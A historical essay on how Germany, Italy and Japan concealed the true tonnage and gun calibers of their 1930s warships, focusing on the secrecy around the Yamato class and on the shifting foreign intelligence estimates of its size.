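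The true figures are in a German naval memorandum of 18 February 1938, which prosecutors used as evidence at the Nuremberg trials and which appears in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships*. The memorandum gives one length and one beam for each ship, but two displacements and two draughts, the actual figure and the one reported to Britain. *Scharnhorst*'s actual draught was 8.55 meters, against a reported 7.50, and *Bismarck*'s was 8.69, against a reported 7.90. The navy had reported the correct length and beam, which a foreigner could check from the shore, but a false draught, which was hidden under water. It had also declared *Scharnhorst*'s gun caliber correctly, perhaps because anyone invited aboard could have measured it.

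The false draughts explain only part of the deception. The declared dimensions of *Scharnhorst* and *Bismarck* produce the declared weights only if each hull filled about 51 percent of the box formed by its length, beam and draught. The actual figures give about 54 and 55 percent. An analyst in London who assumed 55 percent would have calculated nearly 38,000 tons for *Bismarck* from Germany's declared dimensions. That would have been grounds for suspicion but hardly proof, since he could not know how full the hull was.

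Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German navy, admitted the violation at his trial. In *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, he blamed extra bulkheads, which inexperienced designers had added during construction to make the ships harder to sink. The bulkheads made the ships heavier and made them sit deeper in the water, which the navy did not want because Germany's river mouths are shallow. He said the navy had reported only the original design figures.

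Growth during construction may partly explain the false figures for the four battleships already being built, but it cannot explain those for a larger class in the same memorandum, which no yard had started. The larger ships were to displace 56,200 tons, with a draught of 9.60 meters. The navy drew up three alternative declarations for them: 46,850 tons with a draught of 8.40 meters, 45,000 with 8.15, and 43,000 with 7.85. All three gave the same length and beam. The memorandum also advised against declaring more than Britain, Russia or Japan would probably publish, so that nobody could hold Germany responsible for an arms race. When the British prosecutor asked why Germany had not notified Britain of the extra weight, Raeder replied that he could not say.

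Some British officers had been suspicious for years. According to an account reposted by Weapons and Warfare, the Admiralty's chief ship designer inferred from *Bismarck*'s broad beam and shallow draught that Germany intended the ship for the Baltic, and some senior officers agreed. By early 1937 others in naval intelligence argued that the Germans were probably lying about the dimensions. After *Bismarck*'s launch in February 1939, a British diplomat in Hamburg judged that the ship was "drawing a good deal more than she should". By August 1942 the Americans had the weight nearly right. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Tirpitz* (1942) lists *Bismarck*'s sister ship at 41,500 tons standard. Prosecutors supplied documentary proof on 27 November 1945, when they read the memorandum aloud in court, according to the transcript on PHDN, a French history site.

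A larger lie about tonnage would not have lasted, because an expert could tell a 26,000-ton ship from a 10,000-ton one by sight, though not a 31,300-ton ship from a 26,000-ton one. In 1934, when Germany was still barred from building ships over 10,000 tons, Hitler told Raeder to keep the planned increase in the size of *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* secret. Raeder's own lawyer later asked him whether any foreign expert who sighted one of the ships at sea would have known that it was 26,000 tons rather than 10,000. Raeder answered, "Yes, of course."

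In July 1937 the American journal *Proceedings*, as summarized by Warshipsresearch, gave the dimensions of Japan's cruiser *Mogami* as 630 by 60 by 18 feet and remarked that great length and beam with a small draught were characteristic of Japanese shipbuilding. Those dimensions fit the declared 8,500 tons only if the hull filled 44 percent of a box of that length, beam and draught, which would make it very slender. At a more ordinary 55 percent, they give about 10,700 tons, close to the true figure. But an analyst in 1937 would not have known whether 18 feet was the draught of an empty ship or a loaded one. If it was the loaded draught, the discrepancy was much smaller.

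*Mogami*'s armament was another clue to its true tonnage. Papers Past's *Unfit for the Sea?*, a New Zealand newspaper article of September 1938, reports that British designers had fitted only twelve 6-inch guns and six torpedo tubes on a cruiser of 9,000 tons, while Japan claimed fifteen guns and twelve tubes on 8,500. The British naval writer Kenneth Edwards concluded that the Japanese ships must be top-heavy and repeated a story that the navy had removed a turret from each. Edwards was right that the ships had been unstable, a problem that was not new to the Japanese navy, whose torpedo boat *Tomozuru* had capsized in a storm in 1934. But the article does not raise the possibility that the claimed tonnage was false.

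By October 1942 the American recognition sheet for *Mogami* listed both an official 8,500 tons and an estimated 14,000, which was now too high for standard displacement. The sheet still gave a draught of 14 feet 9 inches. A hull that shallow could have weighed 14,000 tons only if it filled 88 percent of the box formed by its length, beam and draught, as a barge might. Someone had revised the weight but not the dimensions. It is hard to tell how much of the excess over the official tonnage Japan intended and how much came from poor design. Warship Projects describes a naval staff that kept demanding more weapons on smaller hulls and designers who gave in at the expense of safety. The beam grew by more than two meters between the design and the finished ship.

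Italy plainly exceeded the Washington limits on purpose. In 1934, while they were still in force, it laid down the first two battleships of the *Littorio* class, which each came out about 6,000 tons over. It is less clear when other navies found out.

The *Zara* cruisers are better documented. Italian naval commanders wanted thick armor, eight 8-inch guns and a speed of 32 knots, but designers found that no ship within the 10,000-ton limit could have all three. The first proposal was almost 4,000 tons over. The designers thinned the armor belt from 200 to 150 millimeters and removed the torpedo tubes, but the ships were still well over 11,000 tons. The commanders accepted the excess before construction started, and Italy declared 10,000 tons.

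The British found out by accident in 1936, when an explosion of aviation fuel forced *Gorizia*, one of the four ships of the class, to put into Gibraltar for repairs. Dockyard inspectors there discovered that the ship was far over the limit. A dry dock removes most of the uncertainty in the formula, because the staff can read the draught as the ship enters and, once the water is out, measure the length, the beam and the whole shape of the hull below the waterline.

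## How Japan hid the size of the Yamato class

The dockyard staff at Gibraltar could measure *Gorizia* because the ship was in a British dock. *Yamato* and *Musashi* stayed in Japanese yards until they were nearly finished, and the Japanese navy worked hard to keep foreigners from getting even a rough measurement of either. It could not hide that it was building battleships, so it concentrated on hiding their weight and the caliber of their guns. It kept the caliber secret until after the war.

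Historians know about these precautions mainly from people on the Japanese side, because the navy destroyed much of the ships' paperwork in 1945. *The Pacific War Papers* (Goldstein and Dillon, 2004) includes essays that Masataka Chihaya, a former Japanese naval officer, wrote in 1947 from what the navy's shipbuilders had told him. Chihaya warned that he knew little about shipbuilding. A Japanese naval designer published another insider account in *Proceedings* in 1953, and the Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Yamato* quotes its description of the secrecy. Popular histories add vivid details that are harder to check.

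### Why the navy wanted secrecy

Japan could not match American numbers, so its planners looked for an advantage in range. According to Chihaya, they thought that only bigger guns could provide it. The navy had built and tested a 19-inch gun around 1920, which gave it some confidence that it could make 18-inch ones. The navy planned to draw the American Pacific Fleet westward and destroy it in one great battle, where a few ships that could hit the enemy from beyond its range might decide the outcome.

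The planners also concluded that the largest battleship the United States could build in reply and still get through the Panama Canal would displace 63,000 tons, carry about ten 18-inch guns and make less than 23 knots. The Japanese naval staff had wanted its own ship to reach 30 knots but settled for 27.

Trench Art's *Japan's Super Battleships Were Awesome* gives a different version, in which the Japanese navy believed that a ship small enough for the Panama Canal, at about 60,000 tons, could not carry guns larger than 16 inches. The disagreement affects how useful the secrecy was. If the canal had limited the Americans to 16-inch guns, Japan would have lost little by letting them find out about *Yamato*. In Chihaya's version, the Americans could have matched its guns by accepting a slower ship, so Japan's advantage would last only until they learned of it. Chihaya was closer to the planners,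 and his version better explains why they took such trouble to hide the ship. Trench Art's version may come from Fujimoto's earlier estimate, which did give the canal-sized ship 16-inch guns.

Chihaya writes that the navy kept the guns secret partly because the treaties prohibited anything above 16 inches. That explains little, because the navy finished its first 46-centimeter gun in March 1938, according to NavWeaps, more than a year after the limits had lapsed. He also writes, more convincingly, that Japan would have lost its superiority in a battle against the American fleet if the Americans had got even the slightest hint of the guns.

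Secrecy could delay the American response. Japan had spent about three years designing *Yamato* and four building it. If the Americans had first learned of its guns when the ship entered service in December 1941, and had worked at the same pace, their ship to match it would have entered service in about 1948. They would probably have worked faster, but even a few years' lead would have lasted through the battle the Japanese navy was planning for.

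The plan also depended on a guess that the United States would neither widen the canal's locks nor build battleships too big for them and keep those ships in one ocean. An American admiral who knew he faced 18-inch guns would have had good reason to ask for either. The guns were less superior than the planners had hoped. According to NavWeaps, they were the most powerful ever installed on a battleship, but a later American 16-inch gun, the Mark 7, came close to matching them at long range.

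### A short hull for its weight

The designers made *Yamato* as short as they could, because they could not have protected a longer hull properly. The short hull also made the ship harder to assess from shore, though nothing suggests that they intended this. Chihaya's table compares the July 1936 plan with older Japanese ships, including *Kii*, a battleship designed in 1920 but never built, and *Akagi*, a large warship of the same period that Japan finished as an aircraft carrier.

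| Ship | Displacement (tons) | Length (m) | Beam (m) | Draught (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yamato*, 1936 plan | 65,200 | 253 | 38.9 | 10.4 |
| *Kii* | 47,500 | 259 | 32.4 | 9.68 |
| *Akagi* | 41,000 | 250 | 32.1 | 9.45 |
| *Nagato* | 34,000 | 212 | 29 | 9.15 |

Length, the easiest dimension to judge from shore, would have badly misled an observer about *Yamato*'s displacement. *Yamato* was only three meters longer than *Akagi* and was shorter than *Kii*. Someone who measured its length perfectly and assumed that its beam, draught and hull form were the same as *Akagi*'s would have estimated about 41,500 tons, which is 36 percent too low. The rest of the displacement came from a beam 21 percent greater, a draught 10 percent greater and a fuller hull, with a block coefficient about 18 percent higher.

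Kure and Nagasaki both have hills close to the water, and anyone looking down from them could have seen each ship's unusual beam, so covering the ships from above was worth considerable effort.

### Money, workers and cameras

The navy needed money from the Diet before the yards could start. It listed part of the battleships' cost under destroyers it did not intend to build, which hid the true price from the Diet and from the foreign officers who read the Diet's papers. A heavier ship costs more, so the true price would have been a clue to the tonnage.

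In February 1936, United Press Association's *Secret Building*, a cable from London, cited a report that Japan was planning surprise naval construction for when the Washington Treaty ended, but added that people still believed Japan's finances would prevent it. Japan made that belief easier to hold by moving part of the cost of the Yamato class elsewhere in the budget.

The shipyard workers saw the hulls every day, so the navy had to control them too. According to *The Yamato battleship*, an article on the history education site History Skills, workers at Kure signed nondisclosure agreements and military police watched them constantly. Chihaya's 1953 account mentions neither measure, but it describes similar treatment at Nagasaki, where the workers who launched *Musashi* learned the hour only the day before.

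The navy also completely restricted photography, according to Weapons and Warfare. A photograph is more useful than a glimpse because an analyst can compare the ship with something of known size in the same picture. Naval Historical Center's *Yamato* reproduces a surviving photograph from the collection of a Japanese officer, Shizuo Fukui. It shows the ship being fitted out afloat at Kure on 20 September 1941, with one of the 46-centimeter turrets in place and the small aircraft carrier *Hōshō* at the edge of the frame. An American analyst could have looked up *Hōshō*'s length and used it to estimate the battleship's, after allowing for the distance between them.

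*Yamato* had by then been out of its building dock for thirteen months. No roof covered it at the pontoon, and passenger trains ran past the harbor. The ban on cameras was one of the few measures still protecting the ship's dimensions. People could look at the ship, but they had to rely on memory.

### The roof at Kure

The navy put a roof over part of the dock where it built *Yamato*. The roof still stands, although the dock has since been filled in. *Hill Overlooking Historic Areas*, a page from Japan's land and transport ministry, describes a hill at the edge of Kure's Miyahara district that looks out over the yard. Without the roof, someone there could have compared the width of the hull with the width of the dock.

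Kure City's *Japan Marine United Kure Works Great Roof*, a local heritage guide in Japanese, asks readers why a shipyard would build such a roof and offers four answers: to keep off rain, muffle noise, block the view, or provide shade. A roof would be useful over any large hull that had to stay in the open for years, so a foreigner who saw one could not be sure the navy had built it for secrecy.

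The covers attracted attention. *The Truth About Japan's "Mystery Ships"*, a wartime American magazine article, described secret warships that were being built under "concealing roofs of bamboo" and had long inspired wild rumors. The roof at Kure has lasted more than eighty years, so the bamboo was probably hearsay, or belonged to another yard. A covered dock could hide a ship's beam from an observer, but the cover also gave him reason to suspect that the ship was unusual.

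### The screens at Nagasaki

Mitsubishi built *Musashi* on an open slipway, across a busy harbor from foreign residents and the American consulate. The hull stood above ground, where a roof alone would not have hidden it, so the yard hung a large curtain of hemp rope around the ship.

Most accounts say the rope weighed a little over 400 tonnes. Weapons and Warfare describes both a rope curtain and a 400-ton camouflage net at Nagasaki, but these are probably the same thing. WW2DB, a hobby database, says the rope covered the whole length of the ship to protect it from aerial photography. It also repeats what it calls an urban legend, that the yard used up all the rope in Japan. Academic.ru's *Japanese battleship Musashi*, an online encyclopedia entry, adds that the builders placed warehouses to block the view.

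Mitsubishi may also have bought one of the viewpoints. MLIT's *Former Glover House* records that the company bought the hillside home of the Scottish merchant Thomas Glover from his son in 1939, while *Musashi* was on the slipway. The house overlooks the harbor. The ministry gives no reason for the sale, and Glover had worked for Mitsubishi as a consultant, so the purchase may have had nothing to do with the ship.

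The attachés in Tokyo had agreed by January 1938 that Japan was building two battleships. WW2DB therefore goes too far in concluding that the screens kept the Americans from knowing about the construction at all.

According to the same database, six bombers with Russian crews and Chinese markings flew over Nagasaki on 20 May 1938, dropped leaflets and photographed the yard. The Americans reportedly examined the picture later and noticed nothing unusual. Even if the story is accurate, the photograph was a poor test of the screens, because the yard had laid *Musashi*'s keel only 52 days earlier and little of the hull would have been visible.

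### Getting the hulls into the water

The navy floated *Yamato* out of its dock at Kure on 8 August 1940 with little ceremony. Three months later it laid the keel of the fourth ship of the class in the same dock.

Concealment was much harder at Nagasaki, where the hull had to slide down a slipway into the harbor, exposing its whole length and beam as it left its screens. Naval planners had begun considering such a launch well before they chose the yard. *Study of the Largest Capital Ship That Can Be Launched from a Slipway* (1935), a top-secret paper in the University of Tokyo's library, considered how big a ship Japan could launch this way with the shipbuilding methods of August 1934.

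According to an account quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money, the yard closed every entrance to the slipway without notice on the afternoon before the launch and cut communications with the outside. The men worked through the night, and *Musashi* went into the water early the next morning, 1 November 1940. Guards on the opposite shore kept people from watching, and the authorities held a citywide air-raid drill to keep residents indoors.

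The crew had fastened about 570 tonnes of chain to the hull to slow it down because the harbor was narrow. *Musashi* traveled 221 meters, one more than the engineers had calculated, and pushed up a wave more than a meter high that flooded homes and overturned fishing boats. The drill could keep people from seeing the ship, but residents whose homes flooded would have known that something very large had entered the harbor.

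Sources disagree about how much *Musashi*'s hull weighed at launch. Chihaya gives 33,384 tons and Weapons and Warfare gives 35,737, perhaps because the higher figure includes the launching gear. *Musashi* was the heaviest warship in Chihaya's table, but the table also lists the British liner *Queen Mary* at 36,700 tons, which contradicts his claim that the launch was a world record. The designers had already made the hull lighter by leaving off the armored deck and using temporary bulkheads in its place to support the decks above. They installed the armor after the launch.

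### A false name for the gun

Roofs and screens worked only against people who came near the yards, so the navy also needed a way to mislead readers of its documents about the gun's caliber. It named the weapon the 40-centimeter Type 94 gun, with "94" referring to the year 1934. Forty centimeters is 15.7 inches, so a clerk or spy who saw an order for parts would have taken it for another 16-inch gun, like those *Nagato* had carried since 1920. The false caliber appeared in every document that used the name, so it could also mislead an enemy who captured the papers.

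The navy also referred to the ships by number instead of name while the yards were building them. *Musashi* was "Battleship No. 2", and the next two ships were Warships No. 110 and No. 111.

Anyone who could measure a gun or a shell would have known the name was false. The armor-piercing shells weighed about 1,460 kilograms and were 46 centimeters across. The navy test-fired the first gun at Kamegakubi, a range attached to the Kure arsenal. According to NavWeaps, the blast pressure 15 meters in front of the muzzle was twice that of *Nagato*'s guns. The blast must have been hard to hide from anyone living nearby.

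The rumor of tests with 16-inch and 18-inch guns, which the British ambassador passed to Grew in December 1936, cannot have come from these trials, because the navy did not finish the gun until more than a year later. One possible source is the old 19-inch gun, which the navy used to test full-sized pieces of armor for *Yamato*. The ambassador may have been right about what Japan intended without having any evidence of the actual weapon.

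The secrecy continued after the surrender. On 14 August 1945 the US Navy set up a technical mission to Japan, hoping to reach the yards before anyone could destroy the records. The mission wanted to learn, among other things, the range and power of Japanese guns and the thickness of Japanese armor, according to the Navy Department Library's history of it, *US Naval Technical Mission to Japan*. Its team landed at Kure on 7 October. By then the arsenal had burned papers, according to *One Hundred Trivia About the Battleship Yamato*, a Japanese book. Officers told the investigators that they had destroyed all the range tables for the gun in August. The mission's report on the turrets, which NavWeaps quotes, says that its writers had never seen a complete turret.

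The gun barrels were too heavy to burn or hide. The navy had made 27, of which 18 sank with the two ships. The Americans found the two test guns at Kamegakubi and seven others, at various stages of completion, on a beach nearby. They shipped two of those seven to a proving ground in Virginia in 1946.

### What the yards could not hide

Japan's yards were too small for the ships, and enlarging them was harder to hide than the ships themselves. In the mid-1930s no Japanese yard could hold a hull that large, according to the American broadcaster PBS, and Kure had to deepen its dock by several feet before construction could start. According to Weapons and Warfare, the yards also had to widen and lengthen their building facilities and dredge the approaches. Kure City lists the dock as 270 meters long, 33 meters wide and 11 meters deep. A dock 33 meters wide could not have held *Yamato*, so that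 figure may describe the dock before the navy enlarged it.

Dock construction could reveal some of what the navy was trying to hide with roofs and curtains. After its launch, *Musashi* needed a dry dock, and the navy built a large new one for it at the Sasebo yard. The dock had to be more than 39 meters wide, nearly six meters wider than the widest ship that could use the Panama Canal. Anyone who learned its width could have guessed that Japan was building a ship wider than any American battleship, but could not have been sure, because navies sometimes build docks bigger than they need.

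Fitting out the ship required new lifting equipment. A single 46-centimeter gun weighed about 165 tonnes with its breech, and many pieces of armor weighed more than 100 tonnes. Chihaya writes that the yard needed a floating crane able to lift more than 300 tons, and WW2DB lists two new cranes, of 150 and 350 tonnes. Floating cranes work in the open, so people around the harbor could see them. A foreign engineer might have estimated a crane's capacity from its size, but capacity gives only an upper limit on the loads a crane might have to lift.

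The Kure arsenal made the turrets, and Japan had no ship that could carry them to Nagasaki, so the navy built a transport, *Kashino*. The same Nagasaki yard laid its keel in July 1939 and had the ship ready a year later. It carried one turret at a time. The technical mission put the rotating part of each turret at 2,510 tonnes, while the NavWeaps data table gives 2,774. *Kashino* could carry 5,800 tons of cargo, well above the weight of a turret, so the difficulty must have been the turret's size.

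*Kashino* was probably the most revealing of these works to anyone who knew its purpose, because a navy would not build a special ship to move turrets that its existing ships could carry. But it looked like a freighter of about 10,000 tons, and the turret parts traveled inside the hull.

Yokosuka also had to make changes for the third ship, *Shinano*, which the navy later turned into an aircraft carrier. The yard built it in a dock, as Kure had built *Yamato*. Chihaya dates the keel-laying to 7 April 1940, while Weapons and Warfare dates it to 4 May. *Kashino* also carried gun mountings to Yokosuka.

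### A navy yard and a private yard

Building in secret was much easier at Kure than at Mitsubishi's yard. The navy owned the Kure yard and the arsenal beside it, the dock hid the lower hull, and the ship could float out without a launch. Mitsubishi had to reinforce its slipway, expand the workshops around it and assemble a timber launching platform four meters thick, which took two years. Then it had to bring the main guns from Kure by sea, and the navy had to provide the new dock at Sasebo. Sources on the two ships describe these extra works without giving the cost of the secrecy, but the dates suggest how much time the more difficult site added.

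| | *Yamato* at Kure | *Musashi* at Nagasaki |
|---|---|---|
| Keel-laying | 4 November 1937 | 29 March 1938 |
| Afloat | 8 August 1940 | 1 November 1940 |
| Commissioned | 16 December 1941 | 5 August 1942 |
| Keel to afloat | 33 months | 31 months |
| Keel to commissioning | 49 months | 52 months |

Nagasaki was slightly faster than Kure until the launch, despite the screens, but then took about five months longer to finish its ship. Secrecy explains little of that delay. Weapons and Warfare attributes at least three months of it to a decision to fit out *Musashi* as the fleet's flagship, and another two to *Kashino*, which ran aground during its trials and entered service late. The second explanation is doubtful, because by the same account *Kashino* was ready in July 1940 but did not carry the first gun barrel to Nagasaki until October 1941. Chihaya thought that the yard had finished *Musashi*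 nearly on schedule.

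## What foreign navies believed about the Yamato class, 1936 to 1945

Foreign navies estimated *Yamato*'s size and guns despite Japan's secrecy, but their estimates were poor and for several years got worse. In 1936 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported Japanese designs for ships of up to 55,000 tons. In October 1942, when *Yamato* had been in service for ten months, the U.S. Office of Naval Intelligence estimated the ship at 35,000 tons.

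Most of the American estimates appear in a chronology on NavWeaps, which draws on John Prados's *Combined Fleet Decoded*, a history of American intelligence on the Japanese navy, and Samuel Eliot Morison's official history of the US Navy in World War II. Pyke adds reports from the attachés' files. *46,000-Ton Battleships* (1937), in New Zealand's Hawke's Bay Herald-Tribune, repeated figures from an Italian paper. Warships Research's *Japan intended to launch two battleships in 1941* (2024) summarizes an attaché's report from the month before Pearl Harbor.

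| Date | Who made the estimate | Tons | Main guns | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Captain Rogers, US attaché in Tokyo | 45,000–55,000 (designs) | no figure | NavWeaps |
| 18 Dec 1936 | Attachés in Tokyo, in Grew's telegram | up to 50,000 possible | 16-inch or larger | Grew |
| Nov 1937 | *Giornale d'Italia* | 46,000 | 16-inch | Hawke's Bay Herald-Tribune |
| Jan 1938 | Captain Bemis, US attaché | "considerably" over 35,000 | 16-inch | NavWeaps |
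| Jan 1938 | British, French and German attachés | 45,000 | twelve 16-inch | NavWeaps |
| Jan 1938 | Italian attaché | 46,000, perhaps 50,000 | twelve 16-inch | NavWeaps |
| Jan 1938 | Soviet attaché | barely over 35,000 | twelve 16-inch | NavWeaps |
| Oct 1939 | US attaché | 40,000–43,000 | twelve 16-inch | Pyke |
| Nov 1941 | US attaché | 40,000 | nine 16-inch | Warships Research |
| Oct 1942 | ONI | 35,000 | nine 16-inch | NavWeaps |
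| Spring 1943 | US Pacific Fleet intelligence | no figure | nine 17.7-inch | NavWeaps |
| Feb 1944 | US analysts of the Truk photograph | at least 60,000 | nine 18-inch | NavWeaps |
| June 1944 | Noda Mitsuharu, Japanese prisoner | no figure | larger than 16-inch | NavWeaps |
| 30 Aug 1944 | ONI's weekly bulletin | 40,000 | 16-inch | NavWeaps |
| Dec 1944 | ONI's ship handbook | 45,000 | nine 16-inch | Pyke |
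| *Actual* | | *62,315 standard* | *nine 18.1-inch* | |

The attachés were in only general agreement on twelve guns in January 1938. Few of the tonnage estimates specified a loading condition. Any that were for full load, at which *Yamato* weighed about 70,000 tons, were less accurate than they appear.

### Guesses made before construction began

Captain Fred Rogers, who had learned Japanese as a naval intelligence officer, reported in 1936 that Japan would not return to the Washington limits on tonnage or guns. He quoted secret testimony to the Diet in which Navy Minister Nagano said that Japan would now be free to build ships suited to its own needs, an advantage that "obviates the necessity for numerical equality". Grew's telegram of December 1936 described similar reasoning among the attachés in Tokyo. They thought that a well-protected ship of 50,000 tons with guns of 16 inches or more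 might make existing battleships obsolete, which would give Japan equality in quality without equality in numbers.

The attachés were inferring what Japan would want to build, and they were right about its aim. Rogers's range also overlapped with the smaller of the designs that preceded the 65,000-ton plan of July 1936.

Newspaper reports from the same year were less restrained. In February the *Daily Express* claimed that Japan was secretly laying down a 45,000-ton battleship, according to the United Press Association, although Kure did not lay *Yamato*'s keel until November 1937. In May, the Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Expansion* (1936) reprinted a London columnist's report of a 53,000-ton ship with 21-inch guns. The tonnage was closer to the truth than almost anything ONI published during the war, but the guns were too large. The columnist added that such a ship was technically possible,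 since the admiralties of the chief powers had themselves planned ships of up to 57,000 tons.

### The attachés compare notes

By late 1937 the rumored displacement had narrowed to between 43,000 and 46,000 tons. On 7 November the Italian newspaper *Giornale d'Italia* reported that Japan was building three 46,000-ton battleships with 16-inch guns. Officials in Washington were inclined to believe it because it matched the little they knew. The report also appeared just as Japan, Italy and Germany announced an agreement against Communism, which presumably made an Italian source on Japan seem better informed.

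Captain Harold Bemis, who had replaced Rogers, did not believe the higher figures. According to Pyke, he thought Japan's two new ships would not greatly exceed 35,000 tons, but persistent reports from abroad, particularly Italy, led him to review all the evidence and collect his colleagues' opinions. His January 1938 report gave their consensus instead of his own view.

Two of those colleagues had considered an 18-inch gun and ruled it out. The Soviet attaché correctly identified where Japan was developing its heavy guns but thought it could not machine barrels that large without importing the equipment. The Italian attaché believed the Japanese had tested an 18-inch gun and that its powder chamber had burst.

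The agreement among the attachés was weaker evidence than it seemed, because several of the estimates may have come from a single rumor. The attachés talked to one another, and the Italian attaché's figure matched the one in the Italian newspaper. Washington trusted that newspaper because its report fitted what Washington had already heard. The same month, the Manawatu Standard's *Huge Battleships* (1938) relayed a claim by Hector Bywater of the *Daily Telegraph* that reports of 43,000-ton ships were now confirmed, but the item does not explain how they were confirmed.

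Japanese officials could truthfully deny all these figures. The Ashburton Guardian's *Denial of Building* (1938) reports that on 20 January 1938 a naval spokesman denied that Japan was building a 45,000-ton battleship. *Yamato* was about 17,000 tons heavier. Pyke, citing the historian Malcolm Muir, writes that one of the Japanese admirals present could not suppress a smile during another denial, of ships "of 40,000 or 45,000 tons".

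The British government also disclosed little. In March 1939, two members of Parliament asked whether the Admiralty had any information about Japanese battleships of 40,000 to 45,000 tons, and the Admiralty replied that it had none (Hansard, *Japan battleships*). Yet its attaché in Tokyo had estimated the ships at 45,000 tons a year earlier, and his assistant had brought back news of a very large ship at Nagasaki that January.

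### The estimates shrink

The assistant had come as close to measuring *Musashi* as any foreigner did before the war. At Nagasaki he saw welders' lights through the screens around the slipway, and from their spread he judged that the hull was more than 720 feet long. He was right, since it was 839 feet long, but a 35,000-ton battleship could also plausibly have been 720 feet long.

No better observation followed, and the highest American estimate fell from 55,000 tons in 1936 to 43,000 in 1939 and 40,000 in 1941. The rumors of 18-inch guns also lost credibility. In 1941 Puleston, the former head of ONI, called the idea of 45,000-ton Japanese ships with 18-inch guns "improbable". The popular naval writer Fletcher Pratt said that a turret for more than one 18-inch gun was technologically impossible, and that Japan would choose 16-inch guns because the US Navy had done so.

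European yearbooks printed similar numbers. The German *Weyers* for 1940, as quoted in Warships Research's *Japanese 42,500 ton battleship construction in 1940* (2025), listed two ships of 42,500 tons with eight or nine 16-inch guns. *Weyers* correctly placed one at Mitsubishi's Nagasaki yard but put the other at Yokosuka instead of Kure. The French *Flottes de combat* described three ships of 40,000 to 43,000 tons, according to Warships Research's *Japanese 40,000-43,000 ton battleship construction in 1942* (2025). The French yearbook correctly gave the ships nine guns and a speed of 27 knots, but dated the first keels to the end of 1939, two years late.

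*Brassey's* suggested, with some doubt, that three named vessels launched in 1939 might be the new battleships. According to Warships Research's *Japanese battleships under construction in 1941* (2024), one was a seaplane carrier, another was the aircraft carrier *Zuikaku*, and the third, "Kadekuru", did not exist. Once the yards had closed to outsiders, foreign publications were often wrong even about where and when Japan was building battleships.

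The attachés did better on timing. In November 1941 the American attaché reported that Japan had recently commissioned one battleship and would commission another by the end of the year. *Yamato* entered service that December and *Musashi* the following August. He estimated that each ship displaced 40,000 tons, which was 36 percent too low.

British intelligence on the rest of the Japanese fleet had the same strengths and weaknesses. An assessment for Churchill in August 1941 counted the eight aircraft carriers correctly and came close on destroyers, listing 126 when Japan had 112. But it underestimated the displacement of three of the carriers by about 40 percent, according to Weapons and Warfare. It also listed a 14,000-ton armored cruiser with 12-inch guns that Japan had never built.

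### What the Americans learned during the war

A document captured at Tulagi, in the Solomon Islands, confirmed in August 1942 that *Yamato* had nine main guns. It included a crude drawing of the ship but did not help the Americans estimate her weight. Two months later ONI published an estimate of 35,000 tons, the lowest of the period and 44 percent below the true figure.

Better information came piece by piece. In February 1943 a survivor of the submarine *I-1* confirmed the number of guns. That spring the intelligence staff of the US Pacific Fleet listed them as 17.7-inch (45 cm), one centimeter below their true caliber. The source of that figure is unknown. In July a captured Japanese airman revealed that the navy was converting the third ship, *Shinano*, into an aircraft carrier of 50,000 tons. ONI did not believe that the ship could be so large and suggested 30,000 tons, because it had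 wrongly estimated the battleships at about 35,000 tons and a conversion would remove some of that weight.

In October 1943 the Americans intercepted a message that referred to "special type 40 cm" ammunition, Japan's false name for the 46-centimeter guns. The message strengthened the belief that the ships carried 16-inch guns.

The first useful photograph was taken on 4 February 1944, more than six years after Kure laid *Yamato*'s keel. Two long-range Marine Corps aircraft flew from Bougainville to Truk, the Japanese fleet's base in the Caroline Islands, and photographed the lagoon from 23,000 feet. According to Pacific Wrecks (1944), one circled for 20 minutes and the other for 30, under fire from the warships below, and three fighters had reached the second plane's height by the time it left. Cloud hid part of the lagoon, but one picture showed *Musashi*, partly obscured, in a corner of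 the frame. The Japanese noticed the aircraft, and within days most of their fleet had left Truk, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Hailstone*.

Photo interpreters at Pearl Harbor had processed the pictures by 25 February and concluded that the ship had 18-inch guns. The ship designers they consulted estimated that it displaced at least 60,000 tons, which they also considered the minimum for carrying nine guns of that size. The estimate was within 4 percent of the actual figure. But the designers then argued against it, saying that a ship that big would be impractical because of problems with stowage, propulsion, docking and navigation.

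In June the Americans captured Noda Mitsuharu on Saipan. He had been a yeoman, or clerk, to Admiral Yamamoto, the late commander of the Japanese fleet. Edwin Layton, an intelligence officer on the Pacific Fleet staff, had insisted that the guns were 16-inch until Noda repeated the jokes that Japanese sailors told about the "special type" 40-centimeter guns.

ONI discounted the larger caliber in an article on Japanese naval guns in its weekly bulletin of 30 August 1944, which listed *Yamato* at 40,000 tons. Three weeks later the bulletin printed the first reasonably accurate drawing of the ship, copied from the Truk photograph. The new *Jane's* that September named both ships for the first time and gave them 45,000 tons, according to Evening Post's *Japanese Navy* (1944). Its 1938 edition had expected ships of more than 40,000 tons, according to a Dutch newspaper quoted in Warships Research's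 *The Japanese naval shipbuilding program* (2016).

In October 1944, American carrier aircraft attacked both ships in the Philippines, sank *Musashi* and took several clear photographs. ONI's December handbook still listed 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The magazine article *The Truth About Japan's "Mystery Ships"* printed one of the pictures in February 1945 and said any layman could use it to analyze the ship. It estimated that *Yamato* approached the 45,000 tons of the American *Iowa* class and probably had 16-inch guns. By 7 April 1945, when *Yamato* sailed toward Okinawa, American staff officers were using the correct caliber of 18.1 inches.

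### Testing the explanations

The lack of a direct sighting explains much of the error before 1944. The first Westerner to see one of the ships was the naval attaché of Germany, Japan's ally, in October 1942. Once American designers had a photograph, even an obscured one, they revised their estimate to the right tonnage almost at once. Similarly, photographs of the wrecked *Mikuma* in June 1942 showed that the *Mogami*-class cruisers had 8-inch guns, which led both the British and the Americans to correct their records. But ONI still printed 40,000 tons for the *Yamato* class six months after the Truk photograph, and 45,000 after the much clearer pictures from the Philippines.

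The attachés had settled on 16-inch guns in 1938, and ONI listed them a year before the Americans intercepted the message about ammunition, so the false gun name cannot have started the mistake. It probably helped keep the mistake going, since a Japanese naval message seemed better evidence than a rumor. It also supported the low tonnage estimates. If a ship needed 60,000 tons to carry 18-inch guns, an analyst who believed in 16-inch guns had no reason to expect one that large.

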